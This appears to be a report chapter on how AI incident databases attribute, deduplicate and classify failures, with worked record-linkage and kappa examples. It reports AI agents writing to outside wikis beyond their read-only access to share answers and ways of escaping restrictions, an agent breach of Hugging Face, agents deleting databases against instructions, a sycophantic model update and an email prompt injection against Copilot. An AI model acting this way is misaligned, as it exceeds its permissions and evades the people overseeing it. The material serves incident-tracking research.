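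### When people assume that AI was responsible

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the cases were fictitious and that she had not checked them properly. She couldn't explain how they had got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, and did not need to, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

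Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of failures involving large language models, nevertheless included the case among its 48 incidents. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system. This broke the tracker's published rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from.

AI might have been responsible, as many people would guess, since language models are known for inventing plausible precedents. The lawyer denied only that AI wrote the section. She could still have used an AI tool to find cases, or copied the citations from someone else's document without knowing that a model had written it. But a person can also garble or invent a citation, and nothing in the court's findings rules that out.

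Axis describes a screening process that combines a text-matching rule with a check by a language model, which must quote the document exactly. Requiring a quotation guards against the model inventing evidence but doesn't ensure that the evidence supports the label. In this case, a search for "generative artificial intelligence" would find the phrase in the lawyer's denial. Newswire.nz, the outlet that spotted the discrepancy, couldn't determine whether the rule, the model or a human editor had put the case on the list.

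State v. Smith would fail AIID's test because no source establishes that AI was involved. A rule this strict will leave out some real AI failures, because some people deny or conceal their use of AI. But treating every invented citation as proof of AI would be worse for anyone studying the subject. The database would show that AI causes all invented citations, and nobody could use it to find out whether that is true. Editors who want to keep the case could list it as a suspected incident and leave it out of the database's totals, as eBird does with unconfirmed sightings.

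AIAAIC also accepts controversies, so an entry there does not imply that an AI system's output caused anything. For example, a leak of data collected for an AI project could reasonably count as an AI controversy, although AIID would reject it. This scope suits AIAAIC's purpose, but a researcher who wants to merge the two collections to study AI failures first needs to apply the but-for question to each AIAAIC entry.

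Sometimes the reported event never happened. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, to users across the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Some were genuine, including the advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza, but others were fake. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that AI Overviews had never shown the alarming results about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression.

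An editor could not have separated these cases by plausibility, since the glue answer sounds as invented as the rest. Google had an interest in denying them, but it also had the search logs and admitted several embarrassing answers in the same statement, so its denial is more credible than a blanket denial would have been. An editor who has neither the logs nor a way to check where an image came from must judge from the image alone.

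It was unclear who was behind the posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Readers took many of the posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone, but Gizmodo describes many of them as the work of bots acting at their owners' request. Gizmodo compares them to the case of an agent that wrote about its own ban from Wikipedia. That agent's owner, Jacobs, told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

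Even when an AI system is known to have been involved in a public post, it can be unclear whether the behaviour originated with the system or with the person who instructed it. A model that writes a complaint on request has done nothing unusual, whereas one that starts a public campaign without any instruction would be important evidence about AI safety. The posts may look identical, and an account's label as an agent doesn't show whether a model or a person wrote the words. The owner's instructions to the agent would usually show where the behaviour originated, but they are seldom public.

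### Tracing agents on an abandoned German wiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers published evidence that a large group of AI agents had used a German programming wiki, DSEwiki, as a message board. The research group Nightingale Collective led the work. The report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts on several sites, most of them on DSEwiki, which had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that required them to look up facts online. They were supposed to be able only to read web pages, but they found a way to write to them and used the wiki to share answers and techniques for escaping their restrictions.

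There was little doubt about the event, because the wiki's edit history was public and preserved most of the deleted pages. The volume and content of the posts made AI involvement almost certain as well. Identifying the operator took more work, and the researchers relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Names: the agents posted under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26".
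- Network addresses: about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service on which OpenAI runs some of its systems.
- Visits: addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, and browsed it as a person would.
- Timing: the agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after the first visit, and made edits on only two days after that.

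None of this is conclusive by itself. Anyone can choose a username, a model's statements about who made it are unreliable, Azure has many customers, and OpenAI's employees might have looked at the wiki out of curiosity. The agents' sudden silence after the visits is much stronger evidence, because it suggests that someone at OpenAI could switch the agents off.

Even so, an outside customer might have been running the agents on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI might have noticed the activity and closed the customer's account. That would also explain the Azure addresses, the visits and the silence, though it fits the usernames less well. In AIID's terms, the public evidence was stronger for OpenAI as the developer than as the deployer. The researchers hedged their conclusion accordingly: "These appear to be internal OpenAI agents."

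OpenAI settled the question on 5 September, when it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this. Reuters had already quoted unnamed employees who had known about the activity for weeks. OpenAI called the episode the "wiki incident" and an example of misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour departs from what people intend. According to Nolan, the statement did not cover what OpenAI had known or when it had found out. Neither Nolan nor SiliconANGLE reports which model wrote the posts, so a careful record would name OpenAI as developer and deployer and leave the version blank.

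OpenAI's admission did not cover every site where people later found similar messages. Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave its data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Volunteers had not yet linked most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, according to Axios. In a report that Euronext carried, OpenAI did not directly address how many sites its agents had used.

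This search method becomes less reliable once the agents' names and phrases are public, because a prankster can copy them and another company's agents may read them online and repeat them. A matching post from June, with a timestamp that the website controls, is decent evidence of a connection, but one from October is much weaker evidence. Editors should therefore decide attribution for each site on its own evidence and not assume that OpenAI's admission covers them all.

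Secondary accounts soon introduced errors about the event, even though its main facts were public. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI of "nearly 20,000 posts" on the German site, but the researchers had counted about 18,000 across all the sites. The OECD's automated monitor made larger errors. The event began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. Someone who used these dates to work out which version was involved would blame a model that OpenAI had released years earlier.

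Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), states that the agents on the wiki also attacked Hugging Face. The researchers believe a separate group of agents did that. OpenAI ran both groups, so the developer field would be right either way. But an analyst using the entry to learn how agents progress from sharing answers to breaking into another company's network would be studying a progression that probably never occurred.

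### Why public sources seldom reveal the cause

Identifying the system does not explain why it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the chain of causes behind an accident. It divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handles its inputs, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan. Ezell and colleagues use this term only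 to classify behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

In the Replit case, the agent deleted a live database after Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Three explanations fit what Lemkin posted, and each calls for a different repair. The scaffolding may have cut his instruction from a long conversation, which a log of the model's complete input would show. The instruction may have been present and the model issued the command anyway, in which case its reasoning trace (the intermediate text that a model writes before it acts) might help explain why. Or the command may have been harmless in a test database, but the tool was connected to the live one, which the tool's settings would show.

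To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators need three kinds of information:

- Activity logs: the system prompt and user's prompts, any outside text that the agent read, its reasoning traces, its outputs and actions, and the time of each. Logs from the scaffolding matter as well as those from the model.
- System documentation and access: the exact version, a history of recent changes, and settings such as the random seed and temperature, which affect how much the output varies. Investigators may also need access to the same version in order to rerun the event.
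- Tool information: which tools the agent had, what permissions they carried, what they returned, what errors occurred, and the state of each before and after.

Public databases contain almost no AI system logs or documentation because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Much of this material is sensitive, since logs may include a user's private messages and documentation may reveal trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the full versions for investigators who request them.

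Full records of a system's inputs and outputs may not last long. In 2025, Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. If a newspaper reports a failure two months after it happened, the best evidence may be gone by the time an editor reads the article.

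Much can remain unknown about a failure even after researchers and the developer have both published accounts of it. One example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Public documents identify the product and the method of attack, and show that Copilot's filters failed. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, they don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a real request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. They also don't give enough detail to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

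A developer's disclosure can sometimes identify a cause. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a system prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. But even a developer with full access can't always identify the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the records but wrote only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. A model's reasoning trace is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

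Technical causes that editors assign from news reports are closer to hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues cite a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. AIID's method for assigning causes attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", but more information might have shown that the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. They also describe two crashes of the same model of self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database without those details might file both as the same kind of collision with the same technical cause.

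The agents on the German wiki left far more public text than is available for most AI failures, but the researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning traces. They also didn't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing, which affects the likely explanation. If OpenAI's scoring rewarded correct answers however the agents obtained them, the scoring may be part of the cause.

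Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach left gaps. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited it to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, only a few days in its offices. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the published reports describe the task prompt and scoring incentives without releasing them. Blumenthal asked whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the prompt logs for the entire operation. Later in September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment and included six reports. Such reports could add substantially to the information databases hold about causes, but the company still decides which records outsiders see.

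### Is it enough to record allegations?

AIID's editors can reasonably reply to many of these difficulties that the database exists to record public allegations. They add in their guide that an incident's title summarises what sources support and is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation. Volunteers working from news articles, with no power to demand evidence, could hardly promise more. If the editors required proof, the database would miss most events, and companies could stay out of it by refusing to comment.

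This defence works for an archive. A journalist who opens a record, sees "allegedly" and reads the attached sources can decide what to believe. Even Axis's entry on State v. Smith would do little harm to someone who read all of it, because it included the lawyer's denial. Early allegations are also worth keeping because some turn out to be correct. A record created on 4 September that said OpenAI's agents had "allegedly" taken over a German wiki would have been properly cautious, and the company confirmed the central claim the next day.

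The defence does not cover every mistake. AIID's own test requires a source to *establish* that an AI capability was involved, not just allege it. Listing an event in a database of AI incidents implies that AI was involved, however the description is worded. A cautious verb can convey doubt about how much harm a chatbot did, but it is less helpful when the doubt is about whether a chatbot was involved at all.

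The defence also fails when charts and totals drop qualifiers such as "reportedly". The AI Index's total of 362 AIID incidents for 2025 counts admitted and disputed failures equally. AIID labels its fields "alleged developer" and "alleged deployer", but an analyst who downloads the data and shortens those headings to "developer" and "deployer" presents accusations as facts. Someone who sees only the resulting ranking of companies cannot tell how many entries rest on an admission, a court's finding or a single post.

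One wrong entry among Axis's 48 changes its total by about 2%, which hardly matters. Systematic errors matter more. If editors tend to assume AI was involved whenever a court finds an invented citation, the error grows with the number of such cases and could produce a rising trend by itself. Companies that admit failures may also look worse than those that stay silent, because an admission allows editors to name them.

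A better approach would be to record the status of each of the four answers in its own field, using a short list of values such as "admitted", "officially found", "alleged", "disputed" and "unknown". For State v. Smith, the event would be "officially found" and AI involvement "disputed". For the German wiki, OpenAI's role would be "admitted" and the model version "unknown". These values would remain in a spreadsheet even if someone removed the descriptions, and a chart could show confirmed and disputed cases in different colours.

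Filling in four more fields for more than a thousand old incidents would take a small group of editors a long time. They could start with new records and those behind widely cited charts. Until the rest are done, anyone who publishes a count can read a random sample of the underlying records and report how many have a source that establishes AI involvement. For a yearly total of a few hundred, a sample of 50 would take a day or two and give readers a rough idea of how far to trust the total.

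## Finding reports that describe the same event

Once an editor accepts that a report describes a real AI failure, they have to check whether the database already contains that failure. Opening a second record for the same failure makes the count of failures too high, and attaching the report to the record of a different failure makes it too low.

Duplicate entries and wrong merges can cancel out in the total and still distort the data. Suppose editors handle 100 real events, enter ten of them twice, and fold another ten into the records of similar events. The database then shows the correct total of 100 incidents. But duplicates tend to involve famous events, which journalists revisit for months, and wrong merges tend to involve routine ones, such as minor collisions by the same company's cars. A chart of failure types would therefore overstate the famous kinds and understate the routine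 ones. A wrong merge also makes a record unreliable as a case study, because it mixes the details of two events.

Duplicates can distort trends too. Mengesha and colleagues searched OECD AIM for American cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Those numbers are too small to establish a trend, and most of the apparent rise came from more press coverage of the subject.

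### AIID's rules

AIID's editors attach new articles about a known event to the existing incident, as they did with the five reports on the Replit deletion. They do the same with a later lawsuit, recall, fine or apology. For example, if a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the original record. AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, which lists incidents by the parties involved, shows 45 reports for one record about OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in British Columbia.

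A recall notice sometimes reveals crashes that nobody had recorded, and editors can then create incidents for them. They date an incident by the harmful event where possible, and otherwise by the lawsuit. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) dates an allegation that a surgical navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke to the operation in May 2023, although AIID added it three years later. This rule helps editors find duplicates, since two articles about the same operation should be given the same incident date regardless of when they were published.

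Before creating a record, editors search the incident list for the names of the parties, alternative spellings, places, court cases and distinctive phrases. If they still can't tell whether the event is new, Atherton and McGregor instruct them to keep the report and ask for an editorial review.

Variants are harder to handle. They are separate events that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) because they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically. They also wanted to collect many inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test systems against them. Their definition required the "same causative factors", which the current guide relaxes to "substantially similar" ones. If the system is unknown in either event,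 editors should usually link the two as related incidents instead.

Filing an event as a variant adds it to an existing record, so the choice affects the incident count. Editors may create a full incident instead if a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response. AIID has separate incidents for two cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a user's data, one involving a start-up founder's files and the other an engineer's production database. The harms were similar, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the causes were similar too. Another editor might reasonably have filed the second case as a variant of the first.

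AIID can record a campaign both as a whole and in parts. One incident, with 41 reports and a start date of January 2021, covers North Korean workers' alleged use of AI-generated identities to get jobs at Western companies. Editors may also create a separate incident for one part of a campaign if it has its own date, victim or consequence. They link the two records as related, and the same report can support both. Separate records help someone searching for a particular event, but a researcher counting incidents needs to choose either whole campaigns or their parts to avoid counting that event twice.

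Duplicate names cause a similar problem in counts by company. If some records name a developer with "Inc." and others without it, its incidents are split between two entries. AIID has a tool that suggests pairs of similar names, but an editor must decide whether to merge them, because a company and its product can have nearly the same name, as can a parent company and its subsidiary. After a merge, the old entry redirects to the surviving one, and editors can't reverse the merge through the ordinary interface.

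It makes sense to keep doubtful pairs separate and link them, because a missed duplicate is easier to repair than a wrong merge. Merging names can also change a company's incident count without any new failure, so Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

AIID also has software that suggests which incident a new report belongs to. According to AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, a language model called Longformer turns each text into a list of numbers representing its content. The software averages the lists for each incident's reports and shows editors the incidents whose averages are closest to the new text's list. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a similar ranking. It argues that linking reports by hand will become a bottleneck and that editors' judgements may be inconsistent.

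The French version of AIID's post, *Utiliser l'IA pour connecter les incidents d'IA*, gives an accuracy of about 94% for matching held-out reports to their incidents. That is a good result, but every report in the test has a correct match. Editors also have to recognise reports that match no existing incident, and the software returns the closest incidents even for those.

### Harms that don't divide neatly into events

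Some harms have no natural boundary. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families fell into severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

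AIID treats the scandal as one incident, although an editor could justify a separate incident for each family. Splitting it that way would raise the count from one to thousands, more than all the other incidents in the database combined. The incident is also hard to date. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, and that families were still being harmed after the accusations against them ended. Anyone making an annual chart must still assign the incident to a single year.

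Repeated errors by a popular product pose a different problem, because each may be a distinct event with its own victim, but no small team could record them all. A chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of people even if it invents facts in only a tiny fraction of conversations, and translation programs can make the same offensive or gender-biased error for many users. A database that must record every instance needs a quick way to group them, whereas AIID can be selective. Paeth and colleagues also see a role for specialised databases, such as one devoted to political deepfakes.

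Paeth and colleagues describe reports and investigations that group several crashes involving the same vehicle system without giving details that would distinguish them, so an editor who wanted one record per crash would have to guess. Other harms may not be observable in any individual. One AIID incident concerns research suggesting that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the election. The record describes an effect across an audience and doesn't identify any particular viewer who was harmed.

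The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the number of harms. To address this, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a range of harms for each entry. Their search of AIID for the chatbot self-harm question found 12 matching incidents in 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Two broad entries accounted for nearly all of that range. A field for the number of known events or people affected would make such differences visible, even if editors often had to enter "unknown".

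### Calculating the probability of a match

Probabilistic record linkage is a standard statistical method for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who worked at Canada's national statistics bureau, set out the theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The method compares two records field by field and gives more weight to agreements that would rarely happen by coincidence.

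Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees if the records describe the same event. It is below 1 because sources make mistakes, such as giving the date of publication as the date of a crash. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees if the records describe different events. A field that agrees adds log<sub>2</sub>(m/u) to the score, and one that disagrees adds log<sub>2</sub>((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Adding one point to the score doubles the odds of a match.

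Suppose a new report describes a robotaxi collision and matches an incident on file by company, city and week. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Field | m | u | m/u | log<sub>2</sub>(m/u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| City | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Week | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.49 |
| Total | | | | 8.67 |

A shared company is weak evidence that two reports describe the same collision, because one company operates most of the cars. A shared week is much stronger evidence, since two unrelated collisions in the same year would rarely fall in the same week.

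The calculation also needs a prior, which is the probability of a match before any fields are compared. Say the database has 100 robotaxi collisions from the past year, and half of all new reports concern one of them. The prior probability that a new report matches a particular collision is then 0.5/100, or 0.5%. The odds are 1 to 199, and log<sub>2</sub>(1/199) is −7.64. Adding 8.67 gives 1.03, which means odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67% probability that the two describe the same collision.

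Now suppose the company's cars had two collisions in that city that week, hitting a cyclist on Monday and a parked van on Thursday. The reports would still agree on all three fields and score 67%. A program that merged every pair scoring above 50% would combine them and count one collision instead of two.

A fourth field, for what the car hit, could prevent this. If records of the same event agree on this field 90% of the time, and records of different events agree 25% of the time, a disagreement adds log<sub>2</sub>(0.10/0.75), or −2.91. The probability of a match then falls to 21%. If both reports mentioned a cyclist, the probability would rise to 88%.

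Matching on three fields becomes less reliable as collisions become more common. With 1,000 collisions on file instead of 100, and the other assumptions unchanged, the prior falls and the same three agreements give a probability of only 17% that the reports describe the same collision. About two unrelated collisions would agree on all three fields by coincidence. If editors kept merging every report that matched on company, city and week, they would make more wrong merges as the number of collisions grew, and their chart would understate the rise.

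Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. A program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends those in between to a person. Their rule minimizes the number of pairs that need human review for chosen error rates. The 67% pair is an obvious candidate for review because a person could settle the matter by finding the street name or police report number.

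The simple version of the method assumes that fields agree independently of one another. This assumption is often false for robotaxi data. If only one company operates in a city, two reports that agree on the city will almost always agree on the company as well, so counting both agreements exaggerates the evidence. Without the points for the company, the probability in the example falls from 67% to 52%.

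Real events can be as similar as the invented ones. In March 2026, two delivery robots reportedly crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. Atherton lists them as separate incidents because one robot belonged to Serve Robotics and the other to Coco. An article that week that mentioned only "a delivery robot" and a smashed shelter could describe either crash, and an editor would need the exact location or a photograph to tell which.

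AIID could estimate m and u from its own data, because its editors have already linked thousands of reports to incidents. Reports linked to the same incident would show how often sources agree on a date or place (m), and reports on different incidents would show how often they agree by coincidence (u). Any mistakes in the editors' links would affect the estimates, but they would be better than guesses.

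### Duplicates among drug-reaction reports

The World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, VigiBase, has tens of millions of reports, too many to compare by hand. Duplicates arise when a doctor, a patient and a drug company all report the same reaction. These duplicates are hard to find because the reports don't contain patients' names.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, uses a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports. Niklas Norén and colleagues described the method in *A Hit-Miss Model for Duplicate Detection in the WHO Drug Safety Database* (2005), adapting earlier work by the statisticians John Copas and Fay Hilton. In the model, each field in a record is a hit (the true value), a miss (a random value, drawn according to how common each value is in the database) or a blank.

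Let β be the share of all reports with a particular value, and c the probability that at least one of two reports on the same case has a miss in that field. Under this assumption, agreement adds log<sub>2</sub>((1 − c(1 − β))/β) to the score, disagreement adds log<sub>2</sub>(c), and a blank adds nothing. If c is 0.1, agreement on a reaction that appears in one report in a thousand adds 9.8 points, while agreement on one that appears in a quarter of reports adds 1.9. The model also allows for ages and dates that are close but not identical.

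An AI database could use the same principle. Two robotaxi reports are more likely to describe the same event if both name Zhuzhou, a Chinese city that seldom appears in such reports, than if both name San Francisco.

When Norén and colleagues gave the model a record with a known duplicate, it ranked that duplicate first 94.7% of the time. In a second test, on ordinary reports from Norway, it found 63% of the known duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were known duplicates. AIID's 94% figure comes from a test like the first, so its software might also do much worse at detecting whether a match exists.

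In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (2014), Philip Tregunno and colleagues asked national drug agencies to check reports that the program vigiMatch had flagged as possible duplicates. It flagged 2.5% of the reports that had enough information to compare. Reviewers judged 86% of the flagged British reports to be confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain. Most of the others were related in some way, and fewer than 10% in each country were entirely unrelated. The agencies' own procedures had missed 60% of the confirmed duplicates in Britain and 89% in Spain.

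The program flagged 11% of reports taken from medical journals but only 0.5% of those from consumers and others outside the health professions. Several companies may read the same journal article and each report the case in it. AI databases depend heavily on published articles, so they are likely to have the same problem.

Similar but unrelated cases remain difficult for vigiMatch. For example, several children of the same age may receive the same vaccine at school on the same day and faint. A revised version uses dates from the written descriptions and separate models for medicines and vaccines. James Barrett and colleagues reported in 2025 that 92% of the vaccine pairs this version identified were duplicates, but only 54% of the medicine pairs were. Even with standard fields and two decades of development, a person still has to check many of the program's suggestions.

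### How OECD AIM groups news articles

OECD AIM starts from Event Registry's clusters of articles. Once language models have labelled a cluster as an incident or a hazard, another model writes a summary from three leading articles. According to OECD, AIM then checks whether it already has the event:

- Software converts the new summary into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that AIID's software uses.
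- It compares this list with those of existing entries using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have very similar content.
- It selects the ten closest entries, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, judges whether any of them should be grouped with the new one.
- If none should, AIM creates a new incident or hazard.

A database of 17,600 entries contains about 155 million possible pairs, and asking a language model about each would be slow and expensive. Limiting the comparison to ten entries avoids most of that work. But the first selection measures how similar the content is, which doesn't reliably show whether two entries describe the same event. Two collisions involving the same company's cars may have nearly identical summaries, while an article about a crash and one about the resulting trial may have little in common.

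Later coverage of an event causes more duplicates. AIM adds articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it, and OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Lawsuits, investigations and long features usually appear long after those four days. The comparison with existing entries should catch some of these duplicates, but AIM writes each summary when it adds the entry, so an old summary may not mention the developments a new article describes. The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents has at least three AIM entries.

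The four-day limit suits the OECD's aim of following news in real time, since most coverage of an event appears within days. It works poorly for counting events, because the most serious ones stay in the news longest and are therefore the most likely to appear several times. Social-media posts need their own methods for removing duplicates, because people copy and repost them within minutes.

### Why AIM's total is ten times AIID's

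In mid-September 2026, OECD's listing showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 at the end of July and at least 1,836 by late November, so it was probably near 1,700 in September, about a tenth of OECD's total. The databases count different things, so these totals can't show how many AI failures AIID misses, though it certainly misses many.

AIM's total includes hazards, while AIID stores its equivalent, issues, as reports without incident numbers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined AIM in spring 2026, it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If hazards made up the same share in September, AIM had about 11,200 incidents, still more than six times AIID's total.

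AIM also has a lower threshold for creating an entry. Of the 20 newest entries in the September listing, nine were hazards, and all nine concerned warnings, proposals or worries about what might happen. One was a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, about AI's threat to intellectual work. The other 11 entries were incidents, including Iowa's plan for spending $126 million from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. Under AIID's rules, a settlement would normally be added to the record of the original harm.

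Automation accounts for much of the remaining difference. AIM's software examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day, whereas AIID relies on human submitters and editors. AIM's total grew by about 23 entries a day between mid-September and the end of October, while AIID's numbering grew by about two a day between August and late November. Automation finds events that no volunteer read about, including many outside the English-speaking world, but it also creates duplicates that a human editor would probably have noticed.

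AIM's total can also fall. Its OECD listing showed about 17,048 entries when the newest was dated 16 September, about 580 fewer than when the newest was dated 14 September. OECD gives no reason on the page, but the drop may come from its continuing review of entries from before November 2024, when AIM used an older method. That method, described in OECD's *Event Registry data*, included scoring how negative an article's first five sentences were. If the review removes old entries, AIM's historical trend will change along with its total.

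A fairer comparison would start with one narrow question, such as how many robotaxi collisions injured someone in California in 2025. A researcher could remove hazards and general articles from both databases, merge duplicates within each, and match the remaining events between them. That would show which events were in only one database, and the overlap could help estimate how many were missing from both.

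## Classifying incidents consistently

After editors have given each event a single record, they or a language model label it by type of harm, cause and severity. Most published charts of AI failures count these labels, many of which depend on judgement.

When a lawyer files a brief with precedents that a chatbot invented, one reviewer may label the incident by its mechanism, fabrication, and another by its consequence, legal liability. Both readings are correct, but a chart of causes would look different depending on who labelled the database. Having a second reviewer label the same records reveals such differences. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures in AI systems, describes the same ambiguity in its own categories.

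The second reviewer needs to work without seeing the first one's answers, because people tend to accept an existing label unless it is plainly wrong. For *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news articles, a language model proposed labels for 2,285 incidents. Two experts then annotated each one, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts agreed well, but if both started from the model's suggestions, they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions.

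### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of incidents on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 incidents into "severe" and "minor". Each calls ten incidents severe, but only five of these are the same. They also agree that 85 incidents are minor, so they agree on 90 of the 100. Yet two people who each picked ten incidents at random would agree on about 82, because both would call most incidents minor.

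Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. In the example, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

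Kappa depends on the mix of incidents as well as on the reviewers. If each reviewer had called 50 of the 100 incidents severe and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa for a rare label therefore does not always mean that the reviewers were careless.

Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a severity scale, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. The quadratic weighted form allows for this by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

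κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose three reviewers rate five incidents from 1 to 4.

| Incident | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot insults a customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong refund | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaked email addresses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleted database | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Robotaxi injures a cyclist | 4 | 3 | 2 |

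B and C each match A on three of the five incidents, and B uses each rating as often as C does, so ordinary kappa is 0.47 for both pairs. But B is never more than one step from A, and the mean squared difference between their ratings is 2/5, or 0.4. Between A and C it is 8/5, or 1.6. If the ratings were paired at random, the expected mean squared difference would be 1.92 for either pair. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.92 = 0.79 for A and B, and 1 − 1.6/1.92 = 0.17 for A and C.

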